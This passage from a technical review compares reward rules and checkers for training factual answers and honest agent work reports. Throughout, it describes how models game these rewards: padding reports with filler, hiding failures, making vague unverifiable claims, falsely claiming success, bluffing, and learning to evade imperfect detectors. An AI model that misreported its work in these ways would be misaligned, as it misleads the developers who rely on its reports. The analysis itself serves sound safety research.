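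It is much less clear whether training caused the padding. For each method that answered at length, roughly 36% to 46% of the biographies contained filler, with FactGRPO at the low end at 36%. A relevance filter removed 1.1 supported claims per biography from FactGRPO's answers and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On the general instructions, it removed slightly more from FactGRPO's answers (4.4) than from the untrained model's (4.0). The untrained model already padded its answers, and this short training run did little to change that.

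Training was too short to refute the original results. The researchers trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In the method's own setup, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, against a published gain of 21.2, while the supported count fell slightly and the mean reward barely moved. The researchers present this as a result about training on a tenth of the budget, not about the method. They trained each method once, except FactGRPO, which they ran a second time because the first run had left out the relevance term. Adding that term made no measurable difference, although it had been the most useful part of the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Both findings can be right, because at this budget the reward had hardly begun to affect the model.

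### Which remedies work?

**Relevance checks** have the best evidence of preventing padding, but their effect depends on what the judge compares. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer, so adding a few filler claims doesn't lower the reward if the answer is already comfortably better than the reference. In the reproduction, the judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time, which added 0.03 to a mean reward near 0.3. Labelling each claim for relevance and crediting only the relevant ones would discourage filler more directly. The reproduction did this for evaluation and proposes using it as a reward in future work. In evaluation, it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions, though the reproduction's human audit suggests these figures are upper bounds.

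A judge of relevance can also fail in the opposite direction, by tolerating answers that are too short. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* ran into this in December 2025. Under its all-or-nothing rule, the average number of claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies fell from 16.6 to 5.2. Refusals explain some of the drop, since people who read the answers found that the trained model declined about 30% of the questions. But even if those answers contained no claims at all, the rest would have averaged only about 7.4. The researchers tried three ways to stop the shrinkage:

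| Fix | What the reward measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Density penalty | A judge took off up to 0.2 for a bare answer | Answers stayed accurate but still shrank |
| Win rate | A judge compared the information in the answer with that in the original model's | Claim counts hardly rose |
| Claim ratio | Number of claims divided by the original model's number, up to 1 | Claim counts rose, and accuracy was the lowest of the three on every benchmark |

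They suspect that the win rate failed because the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones, even though it was supposed to ignore accuracy. The claim ratio failed because it counts a false claim as much as a supported one.

**Caps** limit how many supported claims earn credit. FactAlign, another of the five reproduced methods, labels an answer as desirable when its score beats the model's own average. The score combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to 100. The reproduction tested the released FactAlign model and found little change in length, with total claims going from 46.0 to 45.2. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. These results are close to what a developer would want, though the test didn't check relevance. A typical answer had too few claims to reach the cap,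 so the credit for supported claims, balanced against precision, probably mattered more.

A tighter cap would help with the six sample reports. If the sum credits at most ten supported claims and subtracts one point for each contradicted claim, Full scores 10 and Padded scores 9, instead of 10 and 28. But Silent could still tie with Full by adding four filler claims, because filler claims within the cap earn as much as useful ones.

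Developers can penalize length, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does alongside a checklist of facts. Without something like the checklist, a length penalty just rewards Terse. Word count is also a poor measure of how many claims an answer makes. In the reproduction, which retrained FactAlign on a smaller model without part of the original training data, average answer length fell from 705 words to 593, but the answers made more claims because claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0.

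**Length-matched comparisons** keep a model from learning to favor short answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tried this with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs differed in precision by more than ten points and in length by no more than about 10%. The trained model made 25.7 supported claims per answer, more than the original model, and reached 67.8% precision, but its win rate was 37.8%. Matching lengths prevented terseness but did not improve relevance, since two answers of equal length can contain very different amounts of filler. The method also needs pairs that a developer selects in advance, which GRPO does not use.

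**Staying close to the starting model** means adding a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from the original's. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used such a penalty, stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, and reported that the number of correct claims stayed nearly constant. How much the penalty contributed is unclear. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also used one, and the win rate still fell to 36.9% with the detail bonus. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reported shorter answers after removing the penalty, but under a rule that favours short answers anyway. The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults, including any tendency to pad.

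### What carries over to agent reports

None of these experiments trained a model on reports of its own work. In the closest ones, the model answered from a supplied document, much as an agent writes a report from its log. Answers still became terse. On these questions, the all-or-nothing training in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reduced the average number of claims per answer from 14.2 to 6.2 for one model and from 8.5 to 4.5 for the other. The share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 35% to 82% for the first model and from 47% to 82% for the second.

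People who test agents already worry about terse reports. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares coding agents' final messages with their command logs and counts, among other things, runs in which the agent edits files and then says almost nothing.

Padding is probably the greater risk under any rule that averages or adds up claims. A model writing about an obscure garden designer has to find true things to say, but an agent can take them from its log. It can report every directory it listed and every file it opened, with almost no risk that the checker will reject those claims. Reports are also short, so each filler claim has more effect. Suppose a report makes six claims and one is false, giving a smoothed average of 5/7. Correcting the false claim raises the score to 6/7, but so does leaving it in and listing seven routine commands (12/14).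 Doing both would score higher still, but listing commands is easier to discover during training. Under the plain average, no amount of filler would match the correction, although each extra command would still raise the uncorrected report's score.

This kind of filler is worse for the reader than an irrelevant paragraph in a biography. Yang and colleagues note that developers use agents' summaries to decide what to review, accept or investigate further. A list of twenty successful commands looks like evidence of careful work and makes a missing or false statement about the tests harder to notice.

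A relevance check for reports would have to start from the user's request, because whether a command is worth reporting depends on the task. "I listed the files in the directory" is useless in a report on a migration, but it fully answers a user who asked what the directory contains. The check would also need to avoid rewarding reassuring language. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environments agents work in, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predicted tool outputs. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. An agent could similarly learn to add statements that everything went smoothly to its account of routine commands, and a general judge of helpfulness might well score that report higher than a short one describing two failed tests.

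## Should one false claim cost the whole reward?

When a rule averages or adds up verdicts, an agent can make up for a false statement by adding true ones. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this. Padded scores 0 however many true claims surround the false claim "all tests pass", so the agent has to correct or delete that claim to earn anything. But a single error by the agent or the checker also cancels the credit for everything else in the report.

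### Evidence for a strict reward

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues tested a strict reward on factual answers, called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. During training, a search program picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a second language model checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if the second model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Because the system doesn't split the answer into claims, it processed answers two to four times faster than a claim-by-claim check.

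The researchers trained two Qwen3 models this way and trained the same models on a continuous claim score for comparison. They then measured the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the models' scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answer quality.

| Model | Reward | Incorrect claims (%) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None (original model) | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
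| Qwen3-8B | Claim score | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (original model) | 66.2 | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Claim score | 46.9 | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary RAR | 37.7 | 43.0 | 12.5 |

Binary RAR removed more errors on both models and left the quality scores almost unchanged. The claim score lowered the larger model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, and the model's answers included more of the true but irrelevant or superficial statements described in the previous section.

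In biographies, Binary RAR cut the larger model's claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the drop was in incorrect claims. That is a good result for a biography. But an agent that learned the same habit would turn False success into a slightly longer version of Silent, by deleting "all tests pass" and keeping the nine true claims, none of which mentions a failure.

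### How much of this comes from strictness?

Unlike the claim score, binary RAR gives only two values, judges the whole answer at once, and penalizes contradictions instead of missing support. Chen and colleagues tested some of the combinations in between. When they turned the claim score into a pass or fail at 50%, quality still dropped. When they kept the whole-answer check but asked for a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the checker scored higher. They conclude that the reward needs to be binary and to judge the whole answer.

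But a pass mark of 50% lets half the claims be false, so none of these variants tests a strict rule on separate claims. The training runs in the previous section that tested such a rule also shortened answers.

Binary RAR can also lead a model to write brief, uninformative answers that leave little to contradict. This happened when the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 0.001, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented it. However, the main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without losing quality, while the run on Qwen3-4B used 0.003, so the safe value probably depends on the model.

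The quality comparison may also make Binary RAR look better than it is. Runs were supposed to stop at a 10% drop, but the claim score's AlpacaEval result fell by almost 23%, so the rule either did not apply to that run or took effect too late.

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues used both Binary RAR and a version of the claim score with the detail and relevance bonuses as baselines. The table gives their combined measure of precision and correct claims, averaged over five sets of questions.

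| Model | Original | Claim score | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and each is ahead on some models. The rerun also didn't reproduce the large gain in accuracy. On biographies, Binary RAR lowered Qwen3-8B's precision slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas the figures from Chen and colleagues imply a rise from 23.8% to 54.2% for the same model. The rerun used a different judge, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, so the gap could exist because the rerun's training barely changed the model. Even so, only one group's experiments show an advantage for the strict reward.

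### Checking only the weakest claim

A report passes an all-or-nothing test exactly when its worst claim passes:

reward = min over all claims of (1 if the claim is supported, otherwise 0)

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets one false claim cost the whole reward, which avoids checking every claim. One model writes biographies, and a second, the critic, picks one claim in each as probably false. A checker compares only that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic scores 1 and the writer 0. If it is true, the scores are reversed. Training updates both models, so the critic keeps adapting to the writer's current mistakes.

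The critic's skill determines which rule the writer faces. If the critic picks claims at random, it picks a supported one with probability S/T, so the writer's expected reward is the plain average. If the critic always finds a false claim when there is one, the writer faces the all-or-nothing rule. For Padded, the expected reward is 0.967 with the first critic and 0 with the second.

The experiments used 120 people's biographies for training and 50 for testing. They fixed the length at four or eight sentences, which limits how much a model can gain by saying less. With eight sentences, Qwen3-8B reached a precision of 0.889, compared with 0.867 under a method that checks every claim, and needed 5.7 times fewer checks. It made slightly fewer correct claims (24.3 against 25.1) and fewer incorrect ones (3.0 against 3.8).

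The researchers also tried weaker versions on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Every claim checked | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Critic that never updates | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

With a fixed critic, the writer reached the highest precision, but it did so by making fewer claims, both correct and incorrect. The writer soon learned what that critic checked for, and about 81% of the claims the critic picked were correct. With the trained critic, this share rose more slowly and reached about 60%.

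For agent reports, a critic would probably learn quickly to pick "all tests pass" over a claim about how many files a directory contains. But it would still have no reason to object to Silent, which contains no false claims.

### Does the agent need partial credit?

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a report with one false claim scores the same as a report with five, so an agent that corrects four of its five false claims gets no extra reward.

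The lack of partial credit matters less when the agent's attempts vary. Suppose a report has ten claims and each has a 20% chance of being false. About 11% of reports will then have no false claims and pass. If the agent becomes more careful and halves that chance, about 35% pass, so training still rewards greater care on average.

The rule stops working when every attempt in a group fails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, points out that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, 81% of groups of four contain no pass. Averaging the claim verdicts would still rank the attempts in those groups.

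Ordinary agent reports seem to be well above that level. In the sample from Yang and colleagues, 63% of reports had no unfaithful claim. If four attempts at a task each passed independently at that rate, all four would get the same reward in only about 17% of groups. The share would be higher in practice, because attempts at the same task tend to contain the same mistakes. On a long, difficult task where the agent nearly always overstates its work, a developer may have to start with an average and switch to the strict rule once some reports pass.

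### How wrong verdicts change the scores

So far, the comparison has assumed that the checker is right. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags a fraction *a* of true claims, independently of one another. An honest report with *n* claims then passes the all-or-nothing test with probability

(1 − *a*)ⁿ

If *a* is 2%, a report with ten claims passes 82% of the time and a report with thirty passes 55% of the time. The expected plain average is 0.98 at either length.

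FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, reads an agent's report together with the record of the work that preceded it and flags unfaithful claims. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, which is the average of its scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, each combining precision and recall. It accepted 97.76% of faithful claims, wrongly flagging about 2.2%, and caught 86.98% of unfaithful ones, missing about 13%.

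The next table uses these two rates to calculate the expected reward under each rule for five of the six sample reports. It omits the Vague report because that report's score depends on how the rule treats unverifiable claims.

| Report | S/T | S/(T+1) | Sum, c = 1 | Sum, c = 20 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.978 | 0.889 | 9.55 | 5.30 | 0.797 |
| False success | 0.893 | 0.812 | 7.86 | −12.50 | 0.106 |
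| Silent | 0.978 | 0.838 | 5.73 | 3.18 | 0.873 |
| Terse | 0.978 | 0.489 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.978 |
| Padded | 0.949 | 0.919 | 26.96 | −1.91 | 0.067 |

With perfect verdicts, Full, Silent and Terse tie under the all-or-nothing rule. With realistic errors, Terse scores highest and Full lowest, because every true claim gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. An agent that knows exactly what happened and says nothing false would still get a higher reward for saying less. To reverse this, a developer would need to add a reward for completeness that favors Full over Terse by more than 0.18. Under the plain average, the three reports stay tied.

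The strict rule still separates honest reports from false ones better than any other rule in the table. Full passes more than seven times as often as False success, and Padded passes less often than either.

Under the sum with a heavy penalty (c = 20), occasional wrong flags reduce the expected value of a true claim, including filler, from 1 point to 0.53. Padded now trails Full by seven points instead of one, and would need 43 true claims instead of 31 to overtake it. But the same errors halve the reward for naming a failure. The detail bonus hardly changes, since wrongly rejecting one of ten supported claims lowers log(1+S) from 2.40 to 2.30.

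These figures assume that the checker's errors are independent. If they cluster in a few reports, for example because part of the log is missing, more of the remaining reports pass than the formula predicts.

Standard GRPO can erase the difference between the average and the strict rule, even though the average takes away much less reward for one false claim. Suppose four attempts produce honest ten-claim reports and the checker wrongly flags one claim in one of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 under the average, and 1, 1, 1 and 0 under the strict rule. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the flagged report has an advantage of −1.73 in both cases. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the report's advantage is −0.075 under the average and −0.75 under the strict rule.

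The average still has one benefit under either algorithm. If the group also contains a report with four false claims, the average gives that report 0.6 and the wrongly flagged honest report 0.9, whereas the strict rule gives both zero.

### How accurate are the checkers?

Checkers for factual writing seem to reject true claims far more often than FaithDetector does. In the audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, verdicts were correct for 97% of accepted claims and 65% of rejected ones. The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled, so some of these verdicts are hard for people too.

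Those percentages describe the checker's verdicts, but the effect of a strict rule depends on how many supported claims the checker rejects. The checker accepted about 35% of the claims in the original model's biographies. If the audit's rates apply there, every 100 claims include about 34 supported claims that the checker accepts and 23 that it rejects, so it rejects 40% of the supported claims. On general instructions, where it accepted 62% of claims, it would reject about 18% of the supported ones. An answer with ten supported claims would then pass a strict test 14% of the time on general instructions and less than 1% of the time on biographies. This may partly explain why strict rules on separate claims shortened biographies so much.

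Much of the problem is missing evidence. The study's checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds nothing to support it. When the researchers replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote long answers. A log of the agent's own commands is much more complete, but FaithDetector can be too strict even with that evidence. In one report, an agent said `npm install` had generated package-lock.json. The file had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked afterwards that the file was there.

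False alarms also become a larger share of all flags as the agent improves. FaithDetector's results imply that about a fifth of the claims in its test were unfaithful, and 9% of its flags were wrong. If training reduced unfaithful claims to 2% of the total and the detector's error rates on true and unfaithful claims stayed the same, more than half of its flags would fall on true claims, and a strict reward would mostly punish honest reports.

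Judging the whole report at once, as Binary RAR does, avoids multiplying the error rate by the number of claims. But the judge then has to detect one false sentence among many true ones, and results on agents are discouraging. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026) asked five language models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones under any prompt, even with the full task specification. For coding agents that worked with personal apps, the best score at telling false successes from failures the agent had admitted was 0.54.

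The customer-service judges took confident closing messages as evidence of success. They also rated a task as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. A developer who used such a judge to score agents would therefore reward them more for lying about a failed task than for admitting the failure.

When each method could flag 10% of the episodes, a simple classifier based on pairs of adjacent words found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and an agent could avoid many flags by changing its wording.

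The judges in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much older than the model behind FaithDetector, and they had to assess a whole episode instead of checking stated claims. A comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests that the instructions matter as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.71% of them and accepted 95.83% of the faithful ones. At those rates, Full would pass a strict test 65% of the time and False success would pass 27% of the time. With FaithDetector, those figures are 80% and 11%.

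### Why training finds the errors that pay

Random errors mainly slow training down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad attempts is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of bad attempts accepted) − (share of good attempts rejected)

At FaithDetector's error rates, the strict rule has a J of 0.69 for Full versus False success and 0.44 for an honest thirty-claim report versus Padded. Training still moves in the right direction as long as J is positive.

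Experiments with artificial errors are consistent with this. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a small model with GRPO while adding random mistakes to the checker that graded its answers. The average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with no added errors, 47.8 when the checker rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of incorrect ones. Wrong acceptances lowered the score more than wrong rejections, but the model still learned in both cases.

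A checker's mistakes are seldom random. FaithDetector's 13% miss rate could mean that every false claim has a 13% chance of going undetected, or that 13% of false claims are of a kind that always goes undetected, such as a vague statement that the service "works as expected". An agent can exploit the second kind of error by making that kind of claim more often, but it can't exploit the first, because it will probably lose the reward for any particular false claim.

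The agent doesn't need to understand the checker to do this. Across thousands of attempts, some reports will happen to contain a false sentence that the checker always accepts. Those reports pass more often than similar ones with false sentences that it catches, so training makes their wording more likely. If the checker always accepts the false claim in False success, that report passes 82% of the time, while the honest report, Full, passes 80% of the time. J is then negative, and training favors the false report. A miss rate measured before training can therefore badly underestimate the rate afterwards.

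Several of the experiments above show models adapting to a checker in this way. The writer in Wu and colleagues learned to evade the critic that was never updated, and the model that Chen and colleagues trained on ratings learned the style that the checker rated highly. In a small test, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* rewrote honest admissions of failure to sound confident, which changed the verdicts of both judges and classifiers in 20–25% of cases. Yang and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Ghosh's signed environments prevent tampering by keeping the logs out of the agent's reach, but a checker can still misread those logs.

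Developers can compensate for random errors in the checker. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates how often the checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an answer and adjusts the rewards to match, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. Applying one fixed correction to a strict report score would be harder, because longer reports are wrongly rejected more often and the rate of wrong acceptances depends on a report's wording.

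A trained critic like the one in Wu and colleagues can adapt when the writer changes tactics. But the critic is rewarded whenever the checker rejects the claim it picked, even wrongly, so it could learn to pick true claims that the checker tends to reject. That would bring back the penalty for long honest reports.

A simpler precaution is to have a second checker review each flag before the reward drops to zero. If both checkers had FaithDetector's error rates and made independent mistakes, honest reports would pass more than 98% of the time even with thirty claims. However, False success would pass 24% of the time instead of 11%. Two checkers built on the same model would probably share some mistakes, but not all. In the package-lock.json case, GPT-6 Astra with a simple prompt accepted the claim that FaithDetector had flagged, so using it as the second checker would have let an honest report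 keep its reward. But it also misses 40% of unfaithful claims, so letting it overrule FaithDetector would let many false reports through.

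## How should an unverifiable claim count?

So far, an unverifiable claim has counted towards a report's total number of claims but received no credit. A developer could instead leave such claims out of the count, subtract a small penalty for each one, or treat them as contradicted. Among the six sample reports, the choice affects only Vague, which has six supported claims and four unverifiable ones like "the service is now more robust". The table gives its score under each option.

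| How an unverifiable claim counts | Average | Sum, c = 1 | Sum, c = 20 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 1.000 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Zero | 0.600 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 0.500 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Same as a contradicted claim | 0.600 | 2 | −74 | 0 |

Full scores 1.000, 10, 10 and 1 in every row. If the developer leaves unverifiable claims out of the scoring, Vague ties with Full under the average and the all-or-nothing rule, and the agent can add any number of reassuring, unverifiable sentences without lowering its score.

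Under a sum, leaving out an unverifiable claim has the same effect as giving it zero. The plain average already gives contradicted claims zero, so giving an unverifiable claim zero treats it like a false one. With a penalty of 0.25 for unverifiable claims, "the service is now more robust" would score lower than a false claim, unless the developer also gives contradicted claims a larger penalty.

The average also doesn't reward the agent for replacing a false claim with a vague one. Suppose the agent replaces "all tests pass" in False success with "the service should work as expected", which can't be verified from the record. The average stays at 0.900. Under the sum with c = 1 and zero for unverifiable claims, the score rises from 8 to 9, and it reaches 10 if the agent writes "two tests fail" instead.

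### What a complete log can settle

Before choosing a reward for unverifiable claims, a developer can reduce the number of them. Suppose an agent claims "I ran the linter" and the log records every command that ran. If the linter command isn't in the log, the claim can be marked false. Marking it unverifiable and giving it a reward of zero would let the agent invent work without risking a penalty.

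A missing log entry proves that an action didn't happen only if the log would certainly have captured it. If the log records only the main agent's own commands, it would miss a linter run started by a build script or a second agent, so "I ran the linter" should stay unverifiable.

Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not show what effects they had. Of the 339 inaccurate claims that Yang and colleagues categorized, 13 misreported an action, such as whether it happened or what it changed. A good log can settle most claims of that kind. Another 25 gave a cause that the evidence did not establish. For example, one agent reported that a particular audio component produced a silent stream. Bypassing a larger part of the system restored the sound, but this didn't show which component was at fault. There may be no agreed test for a claim like "the code is now easier to maintain".

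The agent can often avoid making an unverifiable claim by claiming less. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real application, and said that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent instead report that the test with the mock client finished in 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real application "remains to be checked". A complete log supports both statements, because it shows the test and contains no check of the real startup.

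Agent reports have an advantage over factual answers here, because the log can confirm that an agent did not test something, while a checker can't easily tell whether a model that says "I don't know" about a historical date is telling the truth. Under the sum, the suggested wording earns two points, while the original assurance earns whatever an unverifiable claim is worth. The drawback is that agents can add a new kind of filler by truthfully listing any number of things they did not check.

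### When does a vague claim pay more than a specific one?

Suppose an agent can make a specific claim, which the checker will mark supported with probability q and otherwise contradicted, or a vague one, which the checker will always mark unverifiable. Under the sum, the specific claim is worth q − (1 − q)·c on average, and the vague claim earns a certain amount u. The vague claim is therefore the better choice when

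q < (u + c)/(1 + c)

With u = 0, this is the sum's usual threshold, c/(1 + c), so a heavy penalty for false claims makes vagueness more attractive. Rewarding vague claims raises the threshold further. With c = 1, increasing u from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%.

If the score u for an unverifiable claim is negative, the agent does better to leave out a vague claim than to make it, but it is no more willing to make a specific one. An agent that is unsure why a backup failed will leave out the explanation.

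Leaving unverifiable claims out of the average favors vague claims more than it seems to. A claim too vague to verify leaves the average unchanged. If a report has no errors, its average is already at the maximum, so adding a specific claim can't raise it, and any chance that the claim is wrong lowers the expected average.

The formula is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Such a system should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the costs of errors and refusals. Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty so that the threshold is easy to read. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses

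t/(1 − t)

When u = 0, setting the penalty c to t/(1 − t) makes the threshold exactly t, so a developer who wants 75% confidence sets c to 3.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the instructions, because a model that doesn't know it can't choose the best behavior for every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raises the same problem for training, where a fixed penalty teaches the model a single attitude to risk. An earlier attempt to train with thresholds in the prompt did not make models behave differently at different thresholds, and the 2026 paper proposes a method for teaching them to. An agent trained this way could offer tentative explanations during debugging but only well-supported ones before a release.

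### What happens when an unchecked verdict competes with a checked one

Chow's rule treats q as fixed, but training can change how often an agent's specific claims pass. Bottman and Oblomkov studied the effects of such changes in experiments where a model gives a single verdict instead of a report.

In one task, the model says whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program tests that input. A valid counterexample earns r and an invalid one earns nothing. The answer "correct" earns b without any check, because tests can't prove that a function has no bugs. The model therefore earns b even when it calls a buggy function correct.

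Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. In a GRPO group of n answers about a buggy function, suppose k are bluffs and the rest are attempts at a counterexample. Subtracting the group's average reward gives these expected advantages:

bluff: (b − pr)·(n − k)/n

attempt: (pr − b)·k/n

Whatever the mix, the update favors bluffing if b > pr and attempting if pr > b. Honesty should therefore persist when pr/b > 1, the same condition as for vague claims. Adding c to every payoff in the sum, so that a contradicted claim earns 0, gives b = u + c and r = 1 + c.

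Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two conditions used the Python task. In four others, the model judged whether a statement follows from given facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. The reward there was b for answering "it follows" without a valid proof, and r for answering "it does not follow" with a valid list of everything that does. The seventh used school mathematics problems, where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer.

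A run survived if the model was at least 60% honest at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20% honest. For the first two tasks, honesty is the share of buggy functions or underivable statements that the model identifies. For mathematics, it is the share of problems the model answers. "Pretrained on proofs" means that the model first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists.

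| Condition | p before training | Highest pr/b at which all runs collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, pretrained on proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, pretrained on proofs | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
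| Mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most figures in the last two columns come from a single run, and the ranges for Python are wide, so the experiments support the threshold but don't locate it precisely.

Some runs survived slightly below the threshold of 1, and a control experiment shows that this was because the checker's reward depended on valid evidence. The control replaced the checker with a lottery that gave reward r with probability p, whether or not the model's evidence was valid. At the start, the lottery and the checker had the same expected reward. In nine matched pairs of Datalog runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended in between.

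Under the checker, the model got better at producing valid evidence. In the two-level task at a ratio of 0.95, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the current ratio above 1. Honesty fell at first in all four checked runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The title *Honesty Is a Race* refers to the model's need to improve before bluffs replace the attempts it could learn from.

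Runs just above the threshold can also look like failures at first. Half of the functions in the Python task are correct, and early updates on those functions make the model more likely to answer "correct" for buggy ones too. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen coder identified fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi-3.5's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

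When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen coder only on buggy functions, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model called every correct function buggy.

Raising the reward for the honest verdict stops helping at some point. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%. An agent rewarded far more for reporting failures than successes might similarly report failures that never happened. A complete log would contradict many of those reports, whereas a false alarm in the Python task received neither a reward nor a penalty.

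A developer can use a high ratio until the model's success rate has risen, then cut it. The cut should be safe once the current success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1. In one run on the two-level task, the researchers trained at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then cut it to 0.95, calculated from the original success rate. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest after the cut. Models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

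On the three-level task, pretraining on proofs served as the generous phase. At a ratio of 0.92, again calculated from the original success rate, three runs with this phase ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs without it.

The collapsed models on the two-level task still encoded the difference between the two kinds of problem. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still separate them after the collapse, with a score of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. This is why the researchers call the behavior bluffing.

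The pretraining runs may provide the most useful result for agent reports. With b = 0, so that only valid evidence earned a reward, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. This supports giving unverifiable claims no reward, but every correct answer in Datalog has a proof, while some true claims in a report have no evidence in the log. The study also used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and dividing by it would move the threshold.

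The lottery result suggests that the checker should reward better evidence, because an agent can often obtain it. For example, an agent explaining why a backup failed can run one more command to check the disk space. Its claim then passes more often, so it has less incentive to make a vague claim instead.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Several rewards for factual answers assign a separate value to abstaining. If a right answer earns R, abstaining earns u and a wrong answer earns w, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (u − w)/(R − w).

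| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Harshest penalty in *Honesty Is a Race* | 1 | 0 | −9.4 | 90% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

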